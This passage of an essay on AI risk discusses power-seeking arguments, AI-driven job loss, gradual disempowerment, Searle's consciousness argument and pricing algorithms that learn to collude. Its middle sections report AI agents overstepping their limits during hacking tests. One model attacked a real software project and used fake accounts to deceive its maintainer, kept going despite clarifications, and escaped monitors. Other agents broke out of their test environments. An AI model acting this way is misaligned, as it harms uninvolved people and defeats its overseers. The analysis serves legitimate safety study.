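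The reply about the downsides of seeking power works only for a system that is already far superior to people, as premise 6 assumes. Sharadin's objection seems strong for systems that are merely very capable, because a system with a bounded task and a real chance of getting caught can expect to lose more than it gains by trying to seize extreme power. The objection is much less reassuring about moderate forms of the same behaviour, such as taking over one server to finish one job.

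The remaining objection is that trained systems may not maximise anything. Many reinforcement-learning methods strengthen whatever actions led to reward in a given situation, but the reward need not become the system's goal. The result could be a set of competing habits triggered by different situations. Such a system might acquire resources in one setting and ignore them in another, without pursuing power in general.

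Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this method of training does not rule out planning, since a network can learn to plan internally. Planning is also useful for so many tasks that any generally intelligent system would probably have learned it. Habits can be dangerous even without a plan, because training keeps the ones that work, and these may include acquiring resources. They note that people are far from consistent maximisers, yet many would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do it securely.

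They also cite a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because the result concerns optimal behaviour, and a bundle of habits may fall far short of that. The stronger part of their reply is that a system can be inconsistent and still dangerous, and by 2026 there was evidence for this.

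### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

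In the worst case, which AISI (2026) described in October, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

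AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about a fifth, included such actions.

This was misalignment under the rule of asking what the person in charge would have said if the agent had described its plan first. AISI's staff had set a challenge with a defined target, and they treated the attack as a security incident. But AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the case with incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and said the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

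During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggests that the model may have innocently mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. In August AISI was still unsure when, or how fully, the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

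### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested the innocent explanation by replaying the scenario. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications indicating in different ways that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. A simulator replaced the outside world, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

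With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when the researchers asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when the model resumed its task, it went on to prepare or attempt the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. This fell to 3 of 25 runs when the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack.

So a direct prohibition mostly worked, but facts from which the model could have drawn the same conclusion did not. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake about the setting. It also fits the view that trained systems are bundles of habits, because the same model judged the attack correctly when answering a question but did not act on that judgement when working on a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult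 tasks.

The model often had poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was fake. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. In some answers it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of an artificial world, even though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning, all of which favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

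They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish the job. This is a hypothesis, since they had no detailed information about Anthropic's training. But it resembles the o3 result, in which a model acted dishonestly when finishing the task seemed likely to score better.

Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models AISI tested, but others behaved this way too. The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and other parties that were off-limits. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an off-limits party, and the main reason that appeared in models' reasoning when they held back.

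| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
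| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mainly because it ran into or expected practical difficulties, which a more capable model might overcome. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It may have acted differently than it would on the real internet, although the attacks violated its instructions either way.

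Newer Claude models did much better. They also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In a separate analysis of cheating in hacking tests, AISI found that every model cheated sometimes, with no clear trend by capability, and concluded that training methods make a large difference.

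### Finishing the task or taking power

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was most likely trying to complete its assigned task. Getting malicious code into the project and creating the fake accounts were instrumental goals that nobody had asked it to pursue. The incident is therefore good evidence that a capable agent can choose seriously harmful means to an ordinary end, deceive a real person, and persist even when it has enough information to know it shouldn't.

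The case is not evidence of a lasting aim to take power. Everything the AI did in the worst run served one hacking challenge, and each replay started from a summary of that unfinished challenge, so the replays could not have revealed an aim that persists across tasks. The case gives some support to premise 4 of the argument but none to premise 6, since a single maintainer stopped the attack by not accepting the code.

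Another incident that summer came closer to the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. OpenAI had given a large number of agents hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately. The agents coordinated without permission, and hundreds broke out of their test environments and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the case with Ryan Greenblatt and Hjalmar Wijk, said in September that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access, partly because it might be generally useful to the group. We would expect this from premise 3, and no one had instructed the agents to do it. Still, gathering general-purpose resources over a few days of testing is much less than trying to keep control of them permanently.

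### How often it happens

Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that AISI saw no clear sign in August that the same behaviour would occur outside testing, but warned that it could become more common as models become more capable and easier to get.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the largest search for similar cases. It covers four incidents, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four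 incidents and no others as severe.

The rates of 4 in 481 million and 9 in 43 come from very different conditions. The 481 million logs include a great many from training and tests in which the model had no way to reach an outside system, while AISI's 43 runs combined a hard hacking task with open internet access and no safeguards. Neither figure measures the rate in ordinary use, where people give agents real access but mostly for tasks unrelated to hacking.

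The search could also have missed cases. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged one of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A reviewer that reads such reasoning may make the same mistake.

Other companies have also made disclosures. Järviniemi and colleagues list notices from OpenAI about three incidents, together with nine misalignment reports, and a statement by Google that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. These numbers are very small compared with the 22,000 internet crime complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received. Part of the difference is surely real, since far more people are trying to commit fraud with AI than are running hacking tests. But people who lose money to a scammer also usually notice, whereas a company may learn of an agent's break-in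 only by going through old logs. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

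## How AI disrupts an economy and who causes it

People can also lose their livelihoods to AI when no criminal is using it and it does exactly what its owners want. Economists have a fairly simple explanation of how this happens, but it doesn't settle who, if anyone, is responsible.

### When a firm hands a task to a machine

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a set of tasks that either workers or machines can do. A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine costs less per unit of output than a worker. With AI, that cost has to include checking the results.

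Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and handles four documents an hour, so each document costs the firm $10. An AI system costs $2 per document, but someone on the same wage must spend five minutes reviewing each one, which adds about $3.33. The total is about $5.33, so the firm gives the task to the AI system and saves about $4.67 per document.

Most of the new cost comes from reviewing the AI's work. If the review took more than 12 minutes, the firm would keep the worker, even though the AI itself costs only a fifth as much. AI can therefore displace people by becoming more reliable, without getting cheaper, because firms then spend less time checking it.

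Thirty people doing this work for 40 hours a week can process 4,800 documents. Reviewing the same number takes 400 hours, which ten people can do in a week. If a thousand firms made the same choice, 20,000 jobs would be lost, though each firm would have decided to cut only twenty.

The ten remaining jobs may not go to beginners, because a reviewer has to recognise mistakes. Even with a senior employee on $80 an hour, the total would be only $8.67 per document. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés from 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms and found that fewer people were entering junior roles. In their model, firms that adopt generative AI need fewer junior workers because it takes over some tasks and saves labour on others.

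Cheaper output can protect jobs by raising demand. If the firm passes on the whole saving, its price falls by almost half, but customers would have to order three times as many documents to keep all thirty people busy. Such an increase is hard to imagine for insurance claims but easier for translations, since plenty of text isn't worth translating at the old price. Customers who order no more than before can spend the savings elsewhere, which supports jobs in other industries.

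New tasks can also bring people back into work. Somebody has to design checks on the AI's work and handle the cases it gets wrong, and a firm may start selling services that used to cost too much to offer. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks offset much of the displacement in earlier waves of automation, but their model doesn't guarantee that this will happen again. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) also considers the net effect uncertain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026).

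Some evidence supports the optimistic side. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* that French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 later increased both sales and employment. Employment grew even in occupations that other researchers had classified as replaceable by AI. But these firms were using AI that predated ChatGPT. A firm can also grow by taking customers from rivals that then shrink, so growth among adopters doesn't show that the economy as a whole gained jobs.

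### The labour evidence from 2026

The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three groups.

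Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no sign of widespread job losses, despite the large gap among young workers. Young workers in exposed jobs made up less than 6% of the sample, so a 19% shortfall among them is only about 1% of all the jobs.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs. But a hiring freeze hurts young people most whatever its cause, so the fact that they were hit hardest doesn't show that AI was responsible. Records of how people use Anthropic's Claude provide better evidence. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly have the AI do tasks for them, with no similar pattern in those where users mainly have it help with their own work.

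AI may still explain only part of the gap. Comparing employment by occupation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The job market for graduates may have weakened for another reason, or AI may be best at the work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is evidence against interest rates as the cause. But exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the researchers do not claim to have shown causation.

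A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports similar trouble among new graduates. Among those with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found little change in base pay, but they compared pay within occupations. A graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of an office may earn much less even if the pay for both jobs stays the same.

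The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, compared total white-collar employment with its earlier growth trend. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that extending the 2005–2019 trend to the present gave about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number was 31.9 million, so 1.5 million were "missing", mainly because firms had not hired people in the first place. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

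Such an estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar jobs would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than assumed since 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs would fall by about 1.1 million. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, gets a shortfall twice as large by extending the faster growth of 2015–2019, for a somewhat different set of industries. The November report also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

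Output in the main white-collar industries has kept growing while their employment has shrunk, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). The task model predicts this combination when firms automate, but we would also expect it if firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and later found they could manage without them.

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, examined permanent contracts in more than 1,500 occupations in France. Hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell most in the occupations where AI could do the most, but departures also fell most there. The table gives the changes as reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

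| Change since November 2022, ages 21–29 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hires on permanent contracts | −28% | −7.5% |
| Ends of permanent contracts | −23% | −6% |

Exposed occupations make about 75,000 fewer hires a year. Yet firms that use AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. Employment can stay nearly level while hiring falls if fewer workers also leave. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers and normally gains and loses 200 of them a year. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, it gains 144 people and loses 154, so the workforce shrinks by only 1%. But the 56 people who would have been hired have to find work elsewhere.

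Statistics Canada reached a more sceptical conclusion in November, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. A weak job market can reduce youth hiring on its own, but AI could also have a smaller effect. Researchers can look for that effect by checking whether hiring fell more in jobs exposed to AI than in others.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. The American payroll study counts young people in exposed jobs, while the French comparison of firms counts employees of every age, which makes a shortfall of young recruits hard to see. The Burning Glass estimate compares employment with a past trend, so it includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. The payroll study's sample of ADP clients also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

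Employers give a more positive account. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a spring 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers. Among those whose firms had at least explored AI, 46% reported more entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% reported less. These are shares of employers, not jobs, so one large firm that stopped recruiting could outweigh many small firms that each hired one extra person. I put more weight on payroll and contract records than on managers' recollections. Those records make it fairly likely that AI is already reducing openings for young office workers, but they show no large fall in total employment.

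### Employers, markets and machines

Employers and owners are the easiest to blame, because they decide to automate and may keep much of the saving. They also have some choice between using AI to replace people and using it to help them. But competition limits what any one of them can do. If the document firm keeps its thirty workers out of loyalty, an automated rival can charge $7 per document and still make a profit. The loyal firm would then have to match that price and lose $3 on every document, or lose customers, so the thirty jobs are probably not safe for long.

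An employer has more control over how the change happens. It can retrain people, share the savings with them or let the workforce shrink through retirement. These measures protect people who already have jobs, but in 2026 the harm seems to fall mainly on people who never got one. If a firm doesn't advertise a job, the person who would have got it never finds out, and the firm has no particular applicant to compensate.

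This is why the structural answer fits the job losses best so far. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, changing one employer's behaviour would leave the overall risk about the same. Governments still have some control over the process, because they can change the incentives for every firm at once. In the example, a tax of more than $4.67 on each document handled by AI would keep the work with the worker. It would also leave customers paying nearly twice as much as necessary, and foreign competitors might not have to pay it, so it may well be a bad policy. But if a government could prevent a harm and decides not to, it bears some responsibility for the result.

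Whether governments need to step in is disputed. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to compare the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displacement will correct itself without policy. Evidence could help settle both questions. They also disagreed about whether government action is still justified if the transition benefits people on average, which depends on how much weight one gives to those who lose.

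Another answer is that AI agents will increasingly make economic decisions themselves. Pricing algorithms already change some prices without a person approving each change, and a firm could let an agent choose suppliers, assign work and decide whether to fill a vacancy. Suppose the document firm tells such an agent to keep costs down, and it stops advertising junior jobs. This is machine agency, but the agent served the owner's objective, and the owner would probably have approved. The owner remains responsible, as they would if a human manager had made the decision.

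This becomes less convincing if agents run hiring, purchasing and finance at most firms and deal mainly with one another. An owner who overrules the agent might lose money nearly every time, and after a few years the firm might employ nobody able to judge the agent's advice. That would be the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, and it could happen even if every agent did what its owner asked. Most firms are still far from this. A survey of some 7,000 firms by Genre and Parpais at the Banque de France found that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, but mainly in support functions.

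### Gradual disempowerment

People may lose more than wages if the economy stops needing their labour. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future. They think this could follow from current trends and incentives, without an openly hostile AI system.

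The argument starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because firms and governments need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If the thirty document workers go on strike, the firm produces nothing. With only ten reviewers, it can get through a week's strike by releasing documents unchecked and risking errors, and once the AI needs no review, nobody is left whose strike would matter.

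Governments could similarly come to need people less. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and employed. If it could raise the same money from a few AI companies, it would have less reason to do so, much as some governments with large oil revenues can neglect their citizens. Those companies could also use their profits to lobby for favourable rules, while citizens would have lost one of their main ways to resist. Davidson and his co-authors fear that a plotter will take advantage when the state no longer depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it.

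Poverty is a more direct danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path in which AI pushes people out of viable jobs until they cannot afford basic necessities. Regular government payments could prevent that, but they would not restore people's bargaining power, because recipients would depend on whoever controls the payments. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, wants governments to put full employment ahead of cash payments. He would use revenue from AI to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education, and points out that workers get better offers when employers have to compete for them. These jobs would still depend on political support because the government would pay for them.

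Many economists doubt that human labour will ever become useless. Even if AI were better at everything, computing power would be limited, so firms would do best to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. This is a good reason to expect some jobs to survive, but they may not pay well. If the AI in the document example needed no review, no firm would pay a worker more than $2 per document, or $8 an hour. If the AI cost 20 cents per document, a worker could earn at most 80 cents an hour. Everyone could have work at such wages and still have almost no bargaining power.

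A stronger reply is that political power does not depend only on labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. People with shares or pension funds would also receive part of the profits from automation. So the argument needs a further step, in which those who control the AI systems become able to ignore voters or rewrite the rules on ownership. That is possible, but it would probably require deliberate choices by powerful people, which would make the process look more like a seizure of power than an unintended drift.

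Critics also question whether the process could stay gradual. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one both assume that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption may be wrong, because AI companies need customers, electricity and political permission to build, and mass unemployment could threaten all three. A backlash might slow AI down while people still had the power to change course. It might also cause a sudden crisis, with its own dangers.

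The 2026 labour data cannot settle this, since total employment is still growing and firms still need people. But the fall in junior hiring could matter later even if its effect on employment stays small. The Burning Glass report warns that young workers may miss the experience they need to advance. In the document example, the firm relies on experienced reviewers but has stopped training beginners to replace them. When the reviewers retire, the firm may have to trust the AI's work because nobody there can tell whether it is right.

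## Whether an AI needs inner experience to disrupt an economy

The task model of automation has no term for experience, so economists can use it without asking whether a machine feels anything. But some philosophers hold that a machine without consciousness can't want anything, so it can't act against people on its own. If they are right, the danger always comes from the people who build or direct the machine, and there is little reason to list machine agency as a risk.

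### Capability, autonomy, goals and experience

People often treat four different properties as one:

- *Capability* is how well a system performs some range of tasks.
- *Autonomy* is how much it does without a person approving each step.
- *Goal-directed behaviour* means choosing actions that bring an outcome closer and changing course when something gets in the way.
- *Inner experience* means that there is something it is like to be the system. The neuroscientist Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, takes this definition from the philosopher Thomas Nagel.

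A system can have some of these without the others.

| Example | Capability | Autonomy | Goal-directed behaviour | Inner experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank's standing order to pay rent | Very low | High | None | None |
| Chess program that suggests moves to a player | Very high, but only at chess | None | Yes | Almost certainly none |
| *E. coli* bacterium | Low | High | Yes, in a simple form | Probably none |
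| Newborn baby | Low | Low | Very little | Almost certainly |

A standing order will keep paying rent after the tenant has moved out, because it has no goal for the payments to serve. A bacterium does a little better. It alternates between swimming straight and tumbling at random, and its ability to respond to rising glucose levels helps it find food.

Some of the confusion comes from words with two meanings. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) warns that "agency" means something different in AI than in philosophy, so calling an AI system an agent does not give it moral value. "Awareness" is also ambiguous. Newer Claude models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which researchers call *situational awareness*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that this term covers only observable behaviour, such as recognising a test and acting differently because of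 it. A system could do that without feeling anything.

### Searle's argument and the premise that fails

The philosopher John Searle argued in "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014) that inner experience matters to whether AI is dangerous. The essay reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. It relied on Searle's older "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person in a room who knows no Chinese uses a rulebook to match Chinese questions with Chinese answers. The answers might convince a Chinese speaker outside that the person knows the language, but the person understands none of them. Computers also manipulate symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding or consciousness.

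The argument about dangerous machines then goes roughly as follows:

1. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.
2. Without consciousness, a system has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
3. A system with no real motives cannot set out on its own to harm people.
4. So computers that rise up against us by themselves are not a real danger.

Searle accepted that computers could still be dangerous in human hands, and found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill. His argument therefore rules out machine agency as a source of harm, but not human misuse.

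Many philosophers reject the first premise, but the usual reply from AI researchers works even if the first two are true. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". He imagines being given a program and finding from its code that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity. If he then learned that the program would also be conscious when it ran, his prediction shouldn't change, because he based it on the code.

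The third premise fails. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström points out that Searle accepted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A human can form a desire to harm others and act on it, so the duplicate must be able to form some internal state that leads to the same actions, even if it feels nothing. Häggström calls this state a "z-desire", where the z stands for "zombie", the philosopher's term for a being that acts like a person but has no experience.

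Searle's argument doesn't account for the possibility that training produces an objective that no conscious being ever had. A defender of Searle could answer that a machine's z-desires come entirely from its programmers' desires, so a conscious person is still behind any harm, but Häggström's example of a chess program shows why this isn't always true. The programmers give the program the aim of winning, and it adjusts how it evaluates positions by playing many games against itself. It may come to favour putting both rooks on the same file in certain positions, though nobody told it to. The video-game agent that learned to run right instead of looking for the coin moved further from its designers' desires, because they would have rejected what it learned.

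Floridi shows that someone can share Searle's view of computers and still expect them to replace people. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he agreed that digital systems cannot think or know, and compared their intelligence to a toaster's. But he argued that they outperform us in ever more tasks, largely because people have rebuilt the world to suit them. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, thinks Searle has things backwards, and gives computers that run the entire world economy as an example of a danger that comes from behaviour.

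Searle has a point about malice. If software has no real motives, it can't be guilty of anything, and it would be a mistake to let a company blame its program. But economic harm rarely depends on malice even when people cause it, as when the firm automates its document work without any ill will toward its thirty employees.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Trading software caused large losses before anyone seriously suggested that it might be conscious. On 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down about 4% for the day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes that afternoon and then rebounded almost as quickly. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

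At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a falling market. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. High-speed trading programs at other firms bought many of the contracts at first but soon began selling them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

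The rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. In one 14-second period near the bottom, high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Nine per cent of 27,000 is 2,430, so by the program's rule, their trading alone would justify selling about twelve times as many contracts as they had absorbed.

By 2:45, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. But many firms' systems had stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving so sharply. With few serious offers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from their values moments earlier, including some at a penny a share.

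Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, was also trying to manipulate the market that day. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to "spoofing", which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed, but the feedback between volume and selling did not require a dishonest trader or a program that wanted prices to fall.

The software that ruined Knight Capital, a US trading firm, was not pursuing any sensible goal. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installing new code in July 2012 missed one of eight servers, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on, so when the market opened on 1 August, orders sent to the eighth server activated it. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but years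 earlier Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades, so it kept buying and selling.

The server had 212 customer orders to fill. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades, leaving Knight with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some shares and bets of about $3.15 billion against others. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, puts the cost of getting out of these positions at $440 million before tax. The SEC later put it at more than $460 million.

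Neither event disrupted the wider economy for long. Most share prices had recovered by 3 p.m. on the day of the crash, and Knight's owners bore most of the firm's loss. Software would probably have to control more of the economy or be harder to switch off to do lasting damage. A firm can give a program more control without making it conscious, and people may find a program hard to switch off simply because their business depends on it.

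### Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Trading errors are at least easy to notice. Software can also learn to overcharge customers, which may continue for years without any visible failure.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of scores, one for each price it could charge after each possible pair of prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 such pairs, so the table held 3,375 scores. The program usually chose the price with the highest score, sometimes tried another at random, and adjusted the scores according to the profit it made.

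The product cost 1 to make. If the firms competed normally, each would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per round. If they acted together as a monopoly, each would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.338. The programs typically captured 70 to 90% of the difference in profit, so each firm earned about 0.30 to 0.33, which was 36 to 46% more than under competition, at the customers' expense.

Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. To see what kept prices high, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its price too, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back towards their old level. This response, which was stored in two tables of numbers, made undercutting unprofitable. Human cartels use the same threat of a price war to deter undercutting by their members.

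The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a stable market, so it was reasonable to doubt that real firms would see the same thing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, removed part of that doubt by testing pricing agents based on GPT-4 in a similar market. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, without any instruction to collude. Small changes to the wording of their instructions affected prices considerably. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war.

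Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because firms don't usually announce that they have started using pricing software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues used sudden changes in how German petrol stations set prices to infer when they had adopted it. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. This is what we would expect if the programs had learned to compete less, though the economists could not examine the software itself.

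Keeping prices high did not depend on experience, because the tables of 3,375 numbers also learned to do it. This holds even if GPT-4 had experiences, in which case its behaviour alone could not show that experience was unnecessary.

Searle's distinction between real and apparent motives matters here for the law. Competition law in the United States and Europe mainly targets agreements between firms. Two programs that learn to avoid a price war may never have agreed to anything in the legal sense, though customers pay the higher price whether or not there was an agreement.

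### Whether some work requires experience

Russell's thought experiment starts with a finished program and shows that learning whether it is conscious wouldn't change our prediction of its behaviour. It does not show that programmers could write a program with every human ability without also creating experience. Russell says that no behaviour requires consciousness, but that doesn't follow from the thought experiment.

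In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions and argues that only intelligence directly raises the risk of human extinction from AI. Consciousness could still affect that risk indirectly, through what he calls "conscious supremacy". If abilities such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thinking depend on consciousness, developers will eventually stop making progress by enlarging unconscious systems. Developers seeking the missing abilities might then build conscious systems, deliberately or by accident.

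Seth defends *biological naturalism*, the view that only living things can be conscious, and considers consciousness unlikely in AI of the current kind. He also allows that experience might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. If both ideas are right, there could be some work that ordinary computers will never do well, and people who do it would be safe from automation.

Seth's critics mostly attack the first idea. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner considers the approach indispensable but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to build them into a machine. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological view but thinks Seth is wrong to tie it to a theory of the brain as a prediction machine. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong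 "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalism into two varieties and finds neither entirely compelling.

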